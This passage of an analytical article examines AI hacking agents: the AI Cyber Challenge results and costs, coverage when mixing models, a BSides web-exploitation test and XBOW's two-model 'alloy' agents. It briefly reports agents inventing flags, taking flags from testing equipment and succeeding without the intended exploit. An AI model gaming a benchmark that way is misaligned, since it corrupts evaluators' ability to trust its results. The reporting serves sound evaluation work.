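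Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits, and with it $1.5 million in prize money, because of its inaccurate submissions. Only 32% of its patches counted as correct, and the accuracy multiplier took away 16.3 points, leaving it 8.7 points behind. About 44% of all Theori's submissions were correct, so applying the multiplier once to the whole score would have removed almost 10%. The multiplier removed only 7.2% because the rules apply it to each task separately and most of the wrong submissions came in bursts on a few tasks.

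### Fuzzers for simple crashes, models for the rest

All seven teams ran fuzzers and used language models to write patches. They differed in how much of the bug-finding they gave to models. Six had models write inputs, or scripts that produce them, to give the fuzzers a better starting point. Five also had agents read the code, pick out likely bugs and write inputs to trigger them. The other two, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, relied mainly on fuzzing to produce proofs.

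Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted bugs fuzzing alone would find. They gave a parallel fuzzer 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each test program that could reach a planted bug. Over three runs, it found 34 of the 63 bugs, with 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often expect inputs with a complicated structure, which a fuzzer's random changes tend to break.

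Each of the six stronger systems found between 7 and 16 bugs that the fuzzer missed. Most were in tasks built around a code change, where a model could read the change and work out an input that reached the faulty lines. Models were also better than the fuzzer at finding bugs hidden behind encoded text, search patterns or structured files such as PDFs. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug had fuzzers that target chosen parts of the code, but in these tasks they found no bugs that teams without such fuzzers missed.

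A fuzzing-based system can still find many bugs cheaply in model costs. 42-b3yond-6ug spent only $1,100 on model calls and proved 41 bugs, two fewer than Team Atlanta, which spent $29,400. It came sixth because a programming error in how it submitted patches cost it most of those points. (The fuzzing was not free, since its cloud bill was $38,700.)

Cloud computing accounted for more than three quarters of spending across all the teams. A benchmark that counts only model calls would miss most of the cost of running such systems. Team Atlanta planned to set aside a fifth of its cloud budget for overheads such as storage and networking, before any work on a task.

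Patching a known bug costs very little in model calls. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the crash report for each bug and an input that triggers it. Claude Code repaired 33 of the 63 bugs for $119.53 in model calls, or about $3.60 per repaired bug. The other agent, a small patching agent from Team Atlanta's system running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repaired 31 for $221.69. These figures exclude computing, finding the bugs, and a week of expert time per agent to check the patches. The checks mattered because 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the other agent's passed the automatic tests but were wrong.

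Some teams used conventional tools to catch such mistakes. Shellphish ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes before submitting. All 11 of its patches that counted were correct, though its strict filtering may have held back some good ones.

Theori depended least on conventional tools. Its leader, Tyler Nighswander, said that the team's system would still work without its non-AI parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Theori's system produced three correct patches for bugs it had never triggered. Team Atlanta's system could also write patches without a proof, but the team decided against this after testing it on its internal benchmark.

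### Which models did which jobs

The teams chose from models that are now old, but how they divided the work is still informative. The table shows each top team's three most-used models, as listed by Carney, and its spending by provider.

| Team | Most-used models | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 | $6,600 | $20,000 | $2,800 |
| Trail of Bits | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | $600 | $20,600 | none |
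| Theori | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | $8,200 | $3,100 | $200 |

Team Atlanta spent over two thirds of its model money on Anthropic's models, but none of them is among its three most used models. That ranking is presumably by number of calls rather than by spending. If so, the team made many cheap calls to OpenAI's models and fewer, more expensive ones to Claude.

Before the round, Team Atlanta assigned about three quarters of its $50,000 to finding bugs, a quarter to patching and 1% to judging bug reports, which it considered predictable work. It planned to spend twice as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's for patching, and equal amounts on each in its largest bug-finding module.

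Team Atlanta tested its system daily on an internal benchmark, partly to notice when a provider's model suddenly got better or worse. It reports that small models such as GPT-4o-mini often did better on its tasks than larger models, including reasoning models, and suspects that the larger ones reason too much about simple repairs. Its post gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how general this was, but the tasks were narrow, which probably helped the small models.

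Trail of Bits arrived at a similar design in a different way. It broke the work into well-defined steps, used models only where conventional tools fell short, and avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-priced ones would be good enough. Even so, its more than 100,000 requests cost $21,100, an average of at most about 21 cents each, compared with about 4 cents across all teams.

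Price influenced some of the other designs more directly. Lacrosse's patching agent tried cheap models first and switched to expensive ones if those failed. Theori used a model to classify suspected bugs as real or not, and took the probability the model assigned to its answer as a measure of confidence. This takes far fewer tokens than a written explanation, and it let Theori discard weak candidates before paying for an agent to investigate them.

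Team Atlanta also trained a small model, based on Meta's Llama, to fetch the code relevant to a bug. Trail of Bits wrote in *AIxCC finals* (2025) that it knew of no other team that used a custom model of this kind. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contest gave teams little reason to train one, since training was costly and uncertain and the organisers were already paying for the best commercial models.

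These results don't show that one division of work is better than another, because the teams also differed in their models, tools, engineering and luck. Nobody has yet swapped the models within one system while keeping everything else the same. Teams that spent more on model calls generally scored higher, but Shellphish spent only $2,900 partly because it had set its model budget incorrectly.

### What a single contest can show

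The final is good evidence that automated systems could find and repair many bugs in large, real programs in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about which system was best. Each team ran only once, so the results don't show how much its score would vary on a second attempt, and a single error in a script could lose a team dozens of points. Team Atlanta caught such an error hours before the deadline. A rule meant to stop its system from patching test code skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, which would have included files in the contest's projects because the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names.

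The tasks also rewarded reliability more than the ability to solve hard problems. For both finding and patching, a single simple technique was enough for about half the bugs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only applied these techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. Some failures came from limits the teams set themselves. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes to patch each bug, and for one Wireshark bug, building the program took most of that time. One of the team's agents could repair the same bug when tested separately.

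Planting new bugs largely avoids contamination, but it also makes a search more likely to find bugs than it normally would be. BountyBench's choice of software with known bugs has the same effect. The organisers put 63 bugs into 48 tasks, and each bug had to be reachable through a ready-made test program and cause a crash. A few contained the word "flag", as in a hacking exercise. Maintainers searching their own code have no guarantee that a ready-made test program can trigger its bugs.

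The real bugs are a better but still imperfect guide to this kind of work. The teams' total spending comes to about $14,000 for each of the 25 real bugs. This probably overstates the cost of looking for real bugs, since most of the effort went into the planted ones, but it is almost a hundred times the $152 that DARPA compared with bug bounties.

### After the contest

DARPA required all seven teams to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. It offered another $1.4 million in prizes. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* reports that teams can claim this money only by showing they have deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects.

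The released systems can be hard to run. Team Atlanta's original version needs a large cloud installation and several outside services, so the team announced a simpler one for a single workstation. The team also gave $2 million of its prize to a Georgia Tech laboratory, partly to pay for running the system continuously on open-source projects.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still describe the computing requirements as a barrier to adoption. The same Georgia Tech laboratory has started OSS-CRS, a project to make such systems easier to run and combine. So far, the best-documented use of OSS-CRS is in research, since it supplied both the fuzzer and the small patching agent in the tests above. Maintainers have benefited more directly from the contest, because the organisers have reported the 25 real bugs to the affected projects.

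Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make these systems simpler, with fewer specialised components, but they think conventional tools will remain useful. A model can still report a bug that does not exist, and it takes little compute to check by running the program on an input and seeing whether it crashes.

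## Running several models side by side

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the winning system found 43 of the planted bugs, while the seven systems together found 54. Different systems miss different bugs, so a user who can pay for several runs at a task may solve more tasks by dividing the runs among models than by giving them all to the best one. Coverage measures this as the share of tasks that at least one run in a set solves.

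### A test with 54 targets

Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work* describes a test he presented at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2026. A group of open-weight models together broke into 52 of 54 web applications, and a group of closed models broke into 48. The targets came from Argus, a set of 60 deliberately vulnerable applications, six of which Koyalwar discarded as broken. The agents got no source code or hints.

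The open group was Kimi K3, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kimi K3 solved 45 targets on its own, and the other three solved seven more. The closed group was Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.8. Koyalwar left out other companies' models because he had not seen them match Opus, and left out Mythos and Fable because they refused the work.

Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, reports that costs differed by nearly two orders of magnitude between individual models. The cheapest model attempted all 54 targets for well under a dollar, Kimi K3 cost $24.09, and the most expensive open model cost $36.64. Some closed models cost less than some open ones.

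Kimi K3 cost about 54 cents per solved target. The other three open models cost at least $36.64 between them and added seven targets, an average of at least $5.23 per added target, or roughly ten times as much.

Koyalwar doesn't give the spending cap or the number of runs per target, so it is unclear whether the two groups had the same number of runs. He also doesn't list the closed models individually. The BSides Las Vegas (2026) conference programme describes what seems to be an earlier stage of the work, in which four Claude models made 189 attempts on 60 targets. One attempt by each model at each target would have made 240, so some combinations must be missing.

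An earlier test by ProjectDiscovery, the security company where Koyalwar works, shows one way this can happen. The test used the same 60 targets, with a cap of $20 per target and no time limit. The company ran the more expensive models only on targets where the cheaper ones had failed.

| Model | Targets attempted | Newly solved | Total solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 33 | 33 |
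| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 3 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 3 | 51 |

Skipping targets the group has already solved saves money without lowering its coverage. A fair comparison depends on how many attempts each group got at the targets it kept failing. Here every unsolved target got four attempts. The comparison in Koyalwar's test was fair in that respect if the closed models also had four attempts at each target they failed and each open model had one, but this isn't clear from his account.

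The table also can't show how much the stronger models contributed. Sonnet solved 12 of the 27 targets that Haiku had failed on, but a second run of Haiku might have solved some of them too.

Koyalwar himself draws no conclusion from a difference of four targets, because changes to his harness moved the result by more than that. *Introducing Apex* (2026), by Argus's maker Pensar, gives an idea of how large such effects can be. Haiku 4.5 solved 21 of the 60 targets in Pensar's harness, compared with 33 in ProjectDiscovery's. The harness explains only part of this gap, because Pensar stopped each run after 30 minutes and ProjectDiscovery had repaired some of the targets.

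### Coverage under a budget

Suppose a user runs model *m* on every task *k* times, with a separate *k* for each model. Let *p* with subscripts *i* and *m* be the chance that one run of model *m* solves task *i*. All the runs at that task fail with a probability equal to the product of their separate chances of failure, and coverage is 1 minus this product, averaged over the *N* tasks:

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\prod_{m}(1-p_{im})^{k_m}\right]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{m}k_m c_m\le B$$

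Here *c* is each model's average cost per run, including failed runs, and *B* is the budget per task. The best set of runs is the one with the highest *C* within the budget.

In a hypothetical example, model A has an 80% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 10% chance of solving each task in the other half. Model B's chances are 30% in the first half and 60% in the second. Both models have an average solve rate of 45%.

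| Runs per task | First half | Second half | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of A | 1 − 0.2² = 96% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 57.5% |
| Two of B | 1 − 0.7² = 51% | 1 − 0.4² = 84% | 67.5% |
| One of each | 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 86% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 64% | 75% |

A second run of A adds little, because A has usually solved the first half of the tasks already and rarely solves the second half. Repeating B helps more because its success rates on the two halves are less extreme. Running each model once works best because each is strong where the other is weak. The averages hide these differences. Both models average 45%, so a calculation from the averages alone gives 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, for all three sets.

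Mixing models is better for the same number of runs, but prices can reverse this result. If a run of A costs three units and a run of B costs one, then one run of each costs four units, the same as four runs of B. Those four runs cover 76% of the first half and 97% of the second, or about 87% overall, which is more than one run of each covers.

With more money, mixing catches up again:

| Budget per task | All on B | One run of A, the rest on B |
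| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 units | 86.7% | 75.0% |
| 5 units | 91.1% | 87.9% |
| 6 units | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| 7 units | 95.8% | 96.4% |

By the seventh run, B has solved nearly all of the second half, and most of the remaining tasks are from the first half, where A is much stronger. So the right set depends on the budget as well as the models, as does the best single model.

If the user runs the models one after another and stops at the first success, the order affects the cost but not the coverage. Running B first and A only if B fails costs an average of 1 + 0.55 × 3 = 2.65 units per task, compared with 3.55 when A goes first. ProjectDiscovery's cheapest-first order follows the same logic. Up to four runs of B with the same stopping rule would cost only about 2.1 units on average.

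### What can make the estimate wrong

Like pass@*k*, coverage has to be calculated from each task's success rate, which takes several runs per task to estimate. If B's 0.3 and 0.6 were averages, and it always solved 30% of the tasks in one half and 60% in the other but never solved the rest, four runs of B would cover 45% of the tasks, not 87%.

The runs also have to fail independently. ProjectDiscovery found that a single run spoils about 9 of the 60 Argus targets for later runs, for example because the agent changes an administrator's password. Unless the tester resets the target, the second agent attempts a different task from the first. An outage at the provider can also stop every run of the same model. No number of runs can solve a target that doesn't work, and *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found faults affecting 6% of the tasks in existing hacking benchmarks.

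Repeated runs are less useful when a model's settings make it more predictable. Zhuo and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token, to keep chance out of the comparison. That is reasonable for ranking models with one run each, but repeated runs would be very similar.

A mixed set of models is safer when runs may not fail independently. With one run each of A and B, if failures overlap as much as possible, coverage on each half of the tasks equals the better model's rate, 80% and 60%. That averages to 70%, not much below the original 75%. If four runs of B all succeed or fail together, they solve no more tasks than one run.

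Zhuo and colleagues also replaced a $3 cap with a 40-turn cap so that models with different prices could be compared on equal terms. Someone choosing a set of models on a budget still needs to consider price, because a cheap model's main advantage may be that it can make more attempts for the same money.

### Finding the run that succeeded

Coverage is useful only if somebody can tell which run solved the task. On a hacking challenge, this takes almost no effort. ProjectDiscovery gave every target a new random flag and accepted only an exact match, which caught three or four flags that the agents had made up.

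A correct flag doesn't prove that the agent exploited the intended weakness. Koyalwar found that half of all solves departed from the intended path. Some used a different but genuine exploit, which is arguably just as good. But six targets returned the flag without any exploitation, one of them after an ordinary purchase, and several runs took the flag from the testing equipment. Pensar counted 25 captured flags, and a judge accepted 21 of them.

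This problem grows with the number of runs, because a single false success by any model counts for the whole group. Part of the 52 may therefore come from models finding shortcuts over many runs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that evaluators should read the logs, because shortcuts and benchmark faults can raise or lower scores.

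Software can confirm some kinds of bug on real websites, even though these sites have no flags. Dolan-Gavitt's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025) describes such checks at XBOW, a security company that has also tried mixing models within a single run. One check concerns links on a trusted site that forward visitors to another site. The software opens the agent's link in an automated browser and confirms that it starts on the target's site and ends on a domain XBOW has chosen.

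Most defensive work has no such check. If three agents give three accounts of how an intruder got in, an analyst has to choose one or investigate further. Choosing at random brings the success rate back to that of a single run. Voting is often not much better, as the two models from the example show:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run is right | 45% | 45% |
| At least one of three runs is right | 63% | 80% |
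| At least two of three runs are right | 46% | 43% |

The middle row shows the user's results with an automatic check, and the bottom row shows them with a vote that needs two matching answers. Voting makes A more reliable on tasks it usually solves, but it discards the rare successes on other tasks that the extra runs were meant to provide. A vote does better if wrong answers seldom agree and the user accepts the most common answer, but it still can't identify the correct answer when all three answers differ.

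Combining all the agents' reports removes the need for a vote but also combines their mistakes. Amazon's incident-response agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. If a company ran two such agents with independent errors and investigated whenever either raised an alert, it would catch 99.9% of real incidents but dismiss only about 54% of false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a missed incident costs compared with an analyst's time.

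An analyst's time can easily cost more than the model. Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* tested models on finding bugs in source code. Of the bugs Kimi K3 reported, 68.4% were real, compared with 84% to 91% for the other models in the same setup. For every 100 real bugs, Kimi K3 also produced about 46 false reports, and the others produced 10 to 19. If dismissing a false report takes $20 of an analyst's time, those reports cost $920 for Kimi K3 and $200 to $380 for the others. On Koyalwar's targets, where a captured flag confirmed success, the same model looked cheap at 45 cents per attempt.

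Benchmarks can grade this kind of work if their makers know which vulnerabilities are present. *From Controlled to the Wild* proposes matching an agent's findings against a list of known vulnerabilities, using a language model to check whether two descriptions refer to the same bug. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key* pools the findings from three runs per model and reports precision as well as the share of bugs found, so readers can see the effect of extra false reports. Both methods help users choose agents, but nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in a real network, so users still have to sort the findings.

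### How much of a lead is luck

Choosing models from test results is a noisy business. If a model solves 45% of 40 tasks, about the size of Cybench, with one run at each, the standard error of its solve rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{40}}\approx 0.079$$

or about 8 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 60%. For two models tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so the gap would have to be about 22 points, or nine tasks, to stand out clearly from chance.

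Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty in a model's score only up to a point. For model A in the example, the standard error falls from 7.9 points with one run per task to 6.4 with three. No number of runs lowers it below 5.5, because the 40 tasks are only a sample of the work A might be given.

Testing both models on the same tasks helps more, since tasks that both solve or both fail drop out of the comparison. Even so, Koyalwar's result could be due to chance. The open group missed two targets and the closed group missed six. If the closed group also missed the two that the open group missed, the groups differ on four targets, all in favour of the open models. If each of those targets were equally likely to favour either group, all four would favour the same group 12.5% of the time. If fewer of the misses overlap, the evidence is weaker.

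Koyalwar also reports that the smaller of two related models solved 32 targets and the larger 26, and suggests that bigger models are not reliably better at this work. That may be true, but the gap is only slightly larger than its standard error if the scores are treated as separate samples. Hacktron, which sells security testing, reports a similarly surprising result on a single codebase with 15 known bugs, where DeepSeek V4 found eight, GLM 5.2 seven and Claude Opus 4.8 six. Hacktron suggests that safeguards or overthinking held Opus back, but each score has a standard error of about two bugs, so the differences may be due to chance.

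Picking the best of many candidates makes matters worse. If ten models all had a true solve rate of 45% on tasks like these, the highest of their ten scores on 40 tasks would be about 57% on average. The user would pick that model and then see its performance fall back to 45% on new work. Ten models also form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so somebody searching for the best set has many more chances to find a lucky one. (The effect is smaller than for 120 separate models, because sets with members in common tend to be lucky together.)

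Choosing each new model for the tasks it solves that the others missed is especially vulnerable to chance results. A model that solved one hard task by luck appears to complement a model that failed it by bad luck. The usual remedy is to choose the set of models on some tasks and test it on others, or at least to run the chosen set again. Both cost money, so a small, cheap benchmark is attractive.

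### Fifty tasks instead of 200

Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) introduced CTFTiny in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*. It consists of 50 tasks from the NYU CTF Bench, which has 200 challenges from a university hacking contest. They measured each task's difficulty by how many of 12 earlier agent setups, all run on the full set, had solved it. They picked tasks across the range of difficulty, avoiding those that were trivial or prohibitively hard.

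Running a quarter of the tasks costs about a quarter as much but doubles the standard error, from about 3.5 to 7 percentage points for a model that solves half the tasks. Comparisons between two agents lose less precision, because the selection leaves out many of the tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails, which don't help show which agent is better.

Shao and colleagues ran seven models once on each task. The models are old now, but the results show how the benchmark works.

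| Model | Solved out of 50 | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38 | $1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | $0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | $0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | $0.77 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | $0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 11 | $0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | $0.14 |

The costs are apparently per task, so running even the most expensive model on the whole set would cost about $58. A tester could afford several rounds, which would also provide the per-task success rates needed for the coverage formula.

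CTFTiny has too few tasks in each category to show what each model is good at. Shao and colleagues see a clear specialisation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 at exploiting compiled programs, 72.7% to 63.6%. There are only 11 such tasks, so Gemini solved eight and Claude seven. The web and forensics categories are even smaller, with three tasks and two.

CTFTiny scores also don't carry over to the full benchmark, which seems to be harder. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* reports 59% for the newer Claude Opus 4.5 on all 200 challenges, compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 76% on CTFTiny. It also found that models scored 9.5 percentage points higher on a machine with security tools already installed than on a standard one, which is more than many of the gaps between models.

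Even so, the category totals show that Sonnet and Flash might work well together. Adding up the better score in each category shows that the two together solved at least 40 of the 50 tasks. They can't have solved all 50, because Sonnet solved only a little over 40% of the hardest tasks and Flash about 25%. Running Flash first and Sonnet only on Flash's 18 failures would cost about $34 at the average prices, compared with $58 for Sonnet alone. Those 18 tasks are harder and so probably cost more than average, but the pair would still be cheaper if Sonnet cost less than $2.50 per task on them.

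## Two models in one conversation: XBOW's experiment

XBOW, which sells automated security testing of websites, put two models into the same run, where each could see what the other had tried, unlike when a user runs Gemini Flash first and Claude Sonnet only on its failures. XBOW's *Agents Built From Alloys*, published in July 2025, reports that two runs of such a mixed agent, or alloy, solved 68.8% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57.5% for two runs of the best single model.

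The experiment covers one part of XBOW's system, an agent called the solver. Other parts explore a website and pick places to examine. The solver then gets one place and one type of bug to look for, and has to demonstrate the bug. Each test of a site includes hundreds of these tasks. To measure the solver, XBOW packaged such tasks like CTF challenges. The original set became too easy, so XBOW took harder cases from open-source projects it had tested.

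### Eighty turns, then a fresh start

At each turn, the solver issues a terminal command, writes a script or uses one of XBOW's own tools. XBOW stops the solver after 80 turns. Some runs would succeed if they continued, but XBOW finds it more efficient to start a new run without the accumulated misunderstandings and false assumptions. A solver that has wrongly ruled out a login page, for example, rereads that conclusion at every later turn. A new run avoids this, but has to repeat whatever the first run got right.

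Restarting also saves money because it makes the conversation short again. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, one run of 160 turns processes about 12.9 million input tokens, while two runs of 80 turns process 6.5 million in total. Caching reduces the difference in cost.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes the same problem in other hacking agents, whose reasoning gets worse as irrelevant output accumulates. *CP-SynC* (2026) describes a related problem in writing problem descriptions for mathematical solvers, where a model that has made an error may keep repeating it when asked to revise. Gemini's score rose quickly over the first eight revisions and then levelled off at about 52%.

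The best point to restart depends on the task. Claude Mythos Preview needed 206 turns on average to get past V8's sandbox on ExploitBench, so an 80-turn limit would have prevented nearly all of those successes. XBOW's tasks are much narrower than ExploitBench's. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the alloy took a median of 24 turns to craft an exploit. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that XBOW's web benchmark still had the 80-turn limit in May 2026.

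### How an alloy works

The harness keeps a single conversation containing the task, the actions and their results. At each turn it picks one of the two models at random and sends it the whole conversation. It labels all earlier replies as the assistant's, so each model receives the other's messages as if they were its own.

Suppose the harness picks Sonnet first, and Sonnet replies with a command that fetches a page. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. It then picks Gemini and sends it the conversation, in which Gemini seems to have fetched the page itself. Gemini replies with an attempt to log in as an administrator. The next turn could go to either model. An 80-turn run makes 80 model calls, as it would with a single model.

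XBOW attributes the gain to the fact that a hard task needs several good ideas, some of which come more easily to one model and some to the other. In a hypothetical task, an agent needs five ideas, one after another. Model A has a 20% chance per turn of producing each of three ideas, but only a 2% chance for each of the other two. Model B's chances are the reverse. If the agent uses one of the two models at random each turn, every idea has an 11% chance per turn.

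| Agent | Average turns needed | Solved within 80 turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | 115 | 37% |
| B alone | 160 | 17% |
| Alloy of A and B | 45 | 95% |

Running each model once, separately, would solve this task only 48% of the time, even with twice as many turns available. Each model gets stuck for lack of ideas that the other would find quickly, and in separate runs neither can use the other's ideas.

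The example is deliberately extreme. If A had a 12% chance of finding each idea and B had 8%, the alloy would have a 10% chance, worse than A alone. XBOW likewise expects only an average result on tasks where an agent makes steady progress.

### Two runs of each kind

XBOW compares pairs of runs, counting a task as solved if either run succeeds.

| Runs per task | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Two of the alloy | 68.8% |
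| Two of Sonnet 4.0 | 57.5% |
| One of Sonnet 4.0 and one of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% |
| Two of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% |

Every row allows two attempts, so a second attempt can't explain the alloy's lead. The Gemini row rules out the possibility that Gemini is the better model and raises the alloy's score whenever the harness calls it. The Sonnet row shows that the alloy also beats the stronger of its two models. The row with one run of each model is the most useful because it rules out the availability of both models as a sufficient explanation. The remaining difference of 11.6 percentage points comes from mixing the models within a run, or from chance.

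This comparison is cleaner than most because XBOW seems to have changed only the choice of model. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) points out that papers on hacking agents often change the model, the tools or the budget along with the design. The rise from 25% to 55% that XBOW mentions at the start of its post is weaker evidence, since better models came out during the same months.

XBOW shared its data, but its post doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error. If there were 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between the alloy and Sonnet would be about 7 points, or probably somewhat less because both attempted the same tasks.

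De Moor and Ziegler put the alloy's pass rate at 55%. If that refers to single runs on the same tasks, one alloy run did nearly as well as two Sonnet runs, and a second alloy run solved about 31% of the tasks that the first had failed. Continuing a failed run for another 80 turns would therefore be better than restarting only if it solved more than 31% of such tasks.

### Choosing the pair

XBOW's advice is to combine strong models whose successes fall on different tasks, and to call the stronger one more often. It measures how far two models agree with Spearman's rank correlation. Each model's solve rates put the tasks in order from easiest to hardest, and the correlation compares the two orders. Here is an example with five tasks:

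| Task | A's solve rate | A's rank | B's solve rate | B's rank | Squared difference in rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 60% | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 70% | 2 | 70% | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 90% | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 30% | 4 | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 10% | 5 | 20% | 4 | 1 |

With *n* tasks and a difference in rank of *d* on each, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times10}{5\times24}=0.5$$

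The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest correlation of XBOW's pairs, 0.46, and their alloy gained the most.

A low correlation between two models isn't enough to make their alloy perform well. A model that rarely succeeds, and then mostly by luck, would also have a low correlation with the others, and XBOW found that a model far behind its partner can make an alloy perform worse. Too few runs per task also lower the correlation, because the estimated solve rates are then partly noise, so even one model compared with itself would score below 1. XBOW doesn't report that comparison, which makes it hard to say how much of the gap between 0.46 and 1 reflects real differences between the models.

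The two-run results allow another check. If two models have chances *p* and *q* of solving a task, the coverage formula implies that one run of each beats the average of the two same-model pairs by

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{2}$$

In XBOW's results, that advantage is 57.2 − (46.4 + 57.5)/2, or about 5.3 percentage points. If runs are independent, this implies that the two models' solve rates on the same task typically differed by about 32 points (root mean square). Some of that difference comes from Sonnet's general lead, but the models evidently did well on rather different tasks.

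Alloys of models from the same provider, such as Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0, matched only the average of their two members, which XBOW attributes to the models being too similar. The post contradicts this result by also saying that the alloy beat its members whichever models XBOW combined, and it lists both Sonnets among those models.

The pair was also chosen using the same tasks used to measure its gain, so some of the gain is probably luck, even though four models make only six possible pairs.

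Other security work supports the idea that different models succeed on different tasks. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), two open models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, solved the same 84 cryptography challenges. Qwen3-Coder alone solved another 31, and DeepSeek-V3 alone solved another 26. Some of that difference is luck, since many challenges in the collection were solved in only one of 12 runs. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) suggests one source of real differences. With the same framework and tools, some models tend to write complete scripts, while others issue short commands and check each result.

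### Continuing another model's work

Two models with different strengths may not work well in the same conversation. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply in a conversation except the last, which another model wrote. They tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models. On a test of following accumulated instructions, GPT-5-nano did 13 percentage points better when it continued Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversation instead of its own, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 8 points worse when it continued GPT-5-nano's. Switching models had a statistically significant effect for 18 pairs, when chance alone would produce about four.

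These were short conversations, not agent runs. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested longer runs on 500 coding tasks. Partway through, the harness switched once to a stronger or weaker model from the same provider. In one version, the second model received the whole conversation but was not told that another model had written the first part. In another, it received only the task, the edited files and a note that another agent had been at work. The table covers runs in which the switch took place.

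| Switch | Whole conversation | Edited files only | Second model from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 67.5% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 60.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0% | 75.4% | 63.6% |

A weaker model benefits from continuing a stronger one's conversation, but a stronger model does better starting fresh. This fits XBOW's warning about pairing models of unequal strength. It also supports the restart rule, at least for Claude. Letting Opus continue Haiku's conversation cost $1.61 per task, while starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90 and solved more tasks.

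Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much closer in strength than these pairs, and an alloy switches between models many times, so it may not show the same losses. But a user can't predict an alloy's score from its models' solve rates alone and has to test the alloy itself.

### Equal turns, different bills

XBOW gives each agent the same number of turns, but the runs don't cost the same. Each model needs its own cached copy of the conversation. When the harness returns to Sonnet after three turns of Gemini, Sonnet's provider has to process and store everything those turns added.

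The percentage increase in cost is smaller for longer runs. At the sample prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 1,000 new tokens per turn, the input for an 80-turn run with one model costs about 52 cents. An alloy of two models at those prices would cost about 71 cents, or 37% more. For a 20-turn run, the increase is about 66%. The cost doesn't double because much of it is for rereading stored text, and only one model does that at each turn.

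*Switchcraft* (2026) measured this trade-off outside security, using software that picks a model for each turn. Keeping the same model for as long as it seemed good enough cost 7.3% more than choosing again each turn, even after counting the caching discount lost by switching. Switching can therefore save money overall, although Switchcraft chooses a suitable model, while XBOW chooses at random.

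The models' own prices probably matter more. On CTFTiny, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $0.33 per task and Sonnet 4 cost $1.16. At those prices, one run of each would cost about a third less than two Sonnet runs, and XBOW found that both options solve practically the same share of tasks, but it dismisses the mixed pair as uncompetitive. The money for two alloy runs would also pay for at least four runs of Gemini alone. XBOW's results show that the alloy has an advantage per turn, but they don't establish one per dollar because XBOW doesn't report how many tasks those Gemini runs would solve.

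### Repetitions in coding

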